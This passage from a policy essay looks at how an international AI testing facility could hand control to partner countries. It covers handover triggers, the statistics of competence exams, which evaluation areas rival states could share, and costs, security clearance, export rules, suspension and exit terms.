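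Some partners could skip the early stages. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This suggests that Britain could lead a strand from the first day, though the companies may have left out vulnerabilities that CAISI reported to them privately.

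### Four handover triggers

The agreement also has to name the event that moves a partner to the next stage. There are four main options, and someone can stall each of them.

| Trigger | Who can stall it | How the stalling would show |
|---|---|---|
| A date | The lead party, by training partners too little and then asking for an extension | Partners' staff have few logged hours on the machines as the date approaches |
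| A share of use | The lead party, through the schedule | A growing gap between the hours that partners request and the hours they get |
| A test of competence | Whoever sets the exam, by postponing it or changing its content | Cancelled sittings, or a pass mark that the lead party's own team misses |
| A vote | Any group with enough votes to block | The recorded vote |

Share of use is the easiest trigger to distort, including by partners. A partner could reach its share by running a few very long tests if the agreement counted machine hours, or hundreds of trivial ones if it counted completed tests. Neither number is a good measure of how competent the partner's staff are.

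A vote is the most open method, but under the voting rules suggested earlier, the lead party could use its veto over reserved matters to block a handover for years. The founders could instead have a handover take effect unless the board votes to stop it. The lead party would then have to persuade other partners to vote with it.

If the trigger for a handover needs an official's signature, the handover could be delayed for a long time without anyone refusing it, because the post may be empty. The American testing centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and by November the centre still had no permanent leader, the Associated Press reported.

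### Why a date suits a canal better than an AI test

Panama's 20-year timetable suited the canal because the locks barely changed, so both governments could work out in 1979 roughly what Panamanians would need to know in 1999.

Nobody can predict years ahead what a partner's staff will need to know to test AI. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier its estimate had been eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If founders set a handover two years ahead, the tasks would be 8 times longer by then at the slower rate and about 34 times longer at the faster one. Staff who had trained for the slower rate would be prepared for the wrong job, and the lead party could truthfully say that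 they weren't ready.

A fixed date can also keep a capable partner waiting too long. But a date does not depend on the lead party's opinion of its partners, so the agreement could keep one as a backstop. A partner would take over a strand when it passed a competence test or after 12 months, whichever came first. The lead party could postpone the date once, by three months, and only if independent examiners certified that the partner had failed the test. The partner should take over a subject, such as hacking, rather than a named test that might be obsolete by then.

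### A competence test, worked through

The obvious way to examine a partner is to have it and the lead party test the same model and compare their scores, but this exam is easy to design so badly that good partners fail it.

Suppose the model succeeds at 60% of tasks of a certain kind. Each team runs 300 tasks of its own, and the partner passes if the two scores are within 5 points of each other. Even if the teams are equally able, chance will separate their scores. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from its true value by chance:

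- Standard error of each score = √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 300) = 0.028, or 2.8 points
- Standard error of the difference = √(2.8² + 2.8²) = 4.0 points

The tolerance of 5 points is 1.25 times the standard error of the difference. Assuming a normal distribution, a partner exactly as good as the lead party would fall outside that tolerance and fail about 21% of the time.

Using more tasks would make the comparison more precise. Giving both teams the same tasks would also help, because neither team could then draw easier ones. The difference between their scores would depend only on the tasks where one team's run succeeds and the other's fails. If that happened on 72 of the 300 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √72 ÷ 300, or about 2.8 percentage points.

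| Exam | Standard error of the difference | Equally able partner fails |
|---|---|---|
| 300 separate tasks each | 4.0 points | 21% |
| 600 separate tasks each | 2.8 points | 8% |
| 1,200 separate tasks each | 2.0 points | 1% |
| The same 300 tasks, with different results on 72 | 2.8 points | 8% |
| The same 300 tasks, with different results on 36 | 2.0 points | 1% |

Sharing tasks can therefore be worth as much as writing hundreds of new ones. Miller recommended comparing models on the same questions in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), and the same reasoning applies to teams. But both teams then see the tasks, so the examiners should supply a fresh set and collect both teams' results before either sees the other's.

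Widening the tolerance is a poor substitute. With 300 separate tasks and a tolerance of 8 points, an equally able partner would fail less than 5% of the time. But a much weaker partner, able to score only 50% with the same model, would pass 31% of the time, compared with 11% under the 5-point rule.

Repeated attempts at a task also shouldn't be counted as separate tasks, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If a team ran 60 tasks five times each and the correlation between attempts at the same task were 0.5, the 300 results would be worth only 100 separate tasks, and the equally able partner would fail 47% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, corrects for such clustering. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to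 60% too small.

Real benchmarks may be far too short for this purpose. If each team ran 40 separate tasks, the number in Cybench, the scores of two equally able teams would differ by more than the 5-point tolerance over half the time. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a partner whose true score was 5 points too low, each team would need to run about 1,500 separate tasks.

The exam also needs a few safeguards against a lead party that would like its partner to fail:

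- **The lead party's team sits it twice.** If its two scores differ by more than the tolerance, the tolerance is too tight for anyone.
- **The examiners plant a known fault.** They could give one sitting a weaker set-up on purpose, to confirm that the exam notices.
- **Both teams get the same computing budget.** AISI reported in March 2026 that modest limits on computing make models look less capable at hacking tasks than they are. A partner with a smaller budget could look incompetent when it was only poor.
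- **Only low scores count against the partner.** In a test for dangerous abilities, a team that gets more out of the model may have done the better job. With 300 separate tasks, this change alone cuts the equally able partner's risk of failing from 21% to about 11%.

A high score can also come from a lenient judge, and two teams can agree because they made the same mistake, so the examiners should read a sample of the model's answers before they pass anyone.

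### What rivals could open first

The stages so far assume that partners may see most of the lead party's tests. The United States and China would each first ask what a stage would reveal to the other. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assess four areas of safety research against four risks. Joint work might speed up the development of dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

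They judge two areas easier to open. The first is research on verifying claims about AI systems, such as how much computing a training run used. Checking a claim that both sides already know about reveals little new information. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The second is shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights, which mostly record what everyone already knows.

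Sharing infrastructure and evaluations is harder. A rival could use shared computers to build its own models. A test of how well a model attacks a country's networks may require detailed knowledge of those networks. Testers also use techniques to get a model's best performance, and these can directly improve a rival's model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised performance on many tasks and later became part of some reasoning models' built-in instructions.

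This is a problem for a testing facility, because most of its work falls in the riskier half of the ranking. Rivals would have to go through the stages in a different order. They could begin with incident definitions and security standards, then move to open testing software such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which Bucknall and colleagues consider low-risk. Tests for false or biased content could follow. Tests for hacking would come last, if at all. Bucknall and colleagues rank the areas only by risk. They do not try to measure the benefits, and they do not advise rivals to avoid the riskier areas.

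Bucknall and colleagues may rank evaluations too generously. They think evaluations are unlikely to advance AI directly, because evaluations measure abilities without improving them. They concede that a hard test can become a target for developers, but this concession deserves more weight. A large set of automatically scored hacking tasks is close to a training environment, because a developer can run a model on the tasks repeatedly and reward each success.

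Asia Society suggests that the United States and China start instead with nuclear and biological risks, which may be the most workable subject because neither country wants third parties to get such weapons. Bucknall and colleagues identify tests in this field as a source of security leaks. Both can be right, because two governments can want the same safeguard without showing each other the questions they used to check it. American nuclear laboratories have already worked this way with Anthropic to build filters that detect dangerous nuclear requests. They are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

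Rivals could also test each other's models without sharing their tests. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal evaluations on the other's public models in 2025. Neither company had to move staff to a shared building. Two governments could start the same way, although this would leave out unreleased models.

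### What the capacity costs

AISI is the best guide to the cost of running tests independently. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which is at most £660,000 per technical employee. That figure is crude, since it also covers computing, grants and policy staff. At the same rate, a partner leading a strand with a team of 20 would spend about £13 million a year.

The American centre could not afford that on its budget, which FedScoop reports has stayed at $10 million for three financial years. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the centre's budget at $15 million and AISI's at almost $90 million, which would fit Transformer's estimate that AISI has almost six times the centre's funding. In October 2026 Britain announced another £120 million for AISI, but HM Treasury did not say over how many years.

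A second site would cost far more than a strand. AISI's £66 million a year does not cover the computers it has priority access to through the British public computing programme, which is worth over £1.5 billion. Three partners could share the cost of a site of AISI's size for £22 million a year each, if one of them had the computers.

The cost of testing is also likely to grow. Larger computing budgets made little difference to the agents that the institutes tested in July 2025, but AISI has since found that newer models continue to perform better with them. It warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A partner that could afford only cheap tests would tend to overestimate how safe models are.

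One year of generous funding is not enough to build this capacity. Adan and colleagues describe standing capacity as dedicated computers, a permanent team and a mandate of several years, and none of the 12 African projects they cover had all three. Under the founding agreement, partners should make multi-year commitments before they are promised a strand, and the lead party should do the same before it counts as the lead.

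### Clearance and export rules

Some partners will have the money and skill to help run tests but will be unable to take part in the classified ones. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024, and the government's new benchmark of hacking skill is also classified, according to Asia Society. Staff seconded from Japan or Britain would need a clearance that American agencies accepted, and the agencies could still restrict some material to Americans.

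The founders could copy the clearance rules at Urenco's American plant, where staff need clearance from their own government and approval from a regulator. They should also set a deadline, such as 60 days, for the host to answer each request, and have the facility publish the number of late answers, so that a lead party could not quietly use clearance to keep partners at the observing stage. Partners could take over unclassified subjects first, such as fraud or safeguards in different languages, while the slower clearances for hacking and weapons continued.

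Export rules can quickly undo partners' progress toward running the facility. On an American site, the directive of June 2026 would have kept secondees, strand leaders and even a foreign director away from two models. The usual precautions would not have helped, because they all happen before the work begins. Bucknall and colleagues list them as checks on a collaborator's identity and military links, and on whether an item appears on an export control list.

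A better arrangement would be for the host to issue the facility an export licence before the first secondee arrives. The licence would cover the facility's cleared staff and any second site, and the host could revoke it only after a period of notice. A second site would be useful even if the host revoked the licence without notice, because its staff could keep testing models with public weights.

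### Suspension

A lead party could try to delay a handover by suspending the partner shortly before it was due. The voting rules suggested earlier would end a member's suspension after two weeks unless the others extended it, but the partner might miss an exam in that time. The 12-month clock should therefore keep running during a suspension, and a returning partner should take the exam within days.

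The party that asks for a suspension should also have to give a technical reason in writing, and the examiners should comment on it. This matters because the government's own testers appear to have had little influence over the June shutdown. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the directive, Transformer reported, yet the decision came out of a contest among advisers and business leaders with access to the president.

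### Leaving, and who keeps what

Members of the space station and Urenco must give a year's notice before leaving, which makes sense for partners that have to replace an engine or a factory. In a testing facility, the same rule would give a departing member's staff access to new models and tests for a year after it had decided to leave. Access to new material should end within days, while the duty to pay its share could continue for the full year.

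The agreement should also settle who owns the work. The public record shows no right for Kenya to rerun or reuse the tests it helped to build in 2025, Adan and colleagues found. The founders could use these terms:

- **Tests the partner wrote.** The partner keeps them and may use them elsewhere. The facility may go on using them for a year.
- **Tests that several members wrote.** Each of them keeps a copy, but none may publish the tests or train a model on them.
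- **Other members' private tests.** The partner deletes its copies, and an outside auditor checks.
- **Results and logs.** The partner keeps everything it was entitled to see, apart from working instructions for attacks.
- **Model weights.** If a second site holds any, it wipes them on the day the partner leaves, and the auditor confirms it.
- **Money.** The facility refunds machine time that the partner paid for and did not use.

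If the lead party left, it would take the building and probably the best computers. The partners could continue only if the companies' access agreements were with the facility. The American agreements of 2026 are between each company and a government centre, so the partners would lose them immediately. A new facility should sign its own contracts with developers, and these should remain in force whichever member leaves.

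If a partner left on bad terms, the facility would have to treat every private task that partner had seen as exposed, because deleting the files would not make its staff forget them. Replacing all those tasks could take months. One precaution is to show each partner only half of the private tasks. A departure would then expose only that half, and any two partners who had seen different halves could still vouch for the whole test together.
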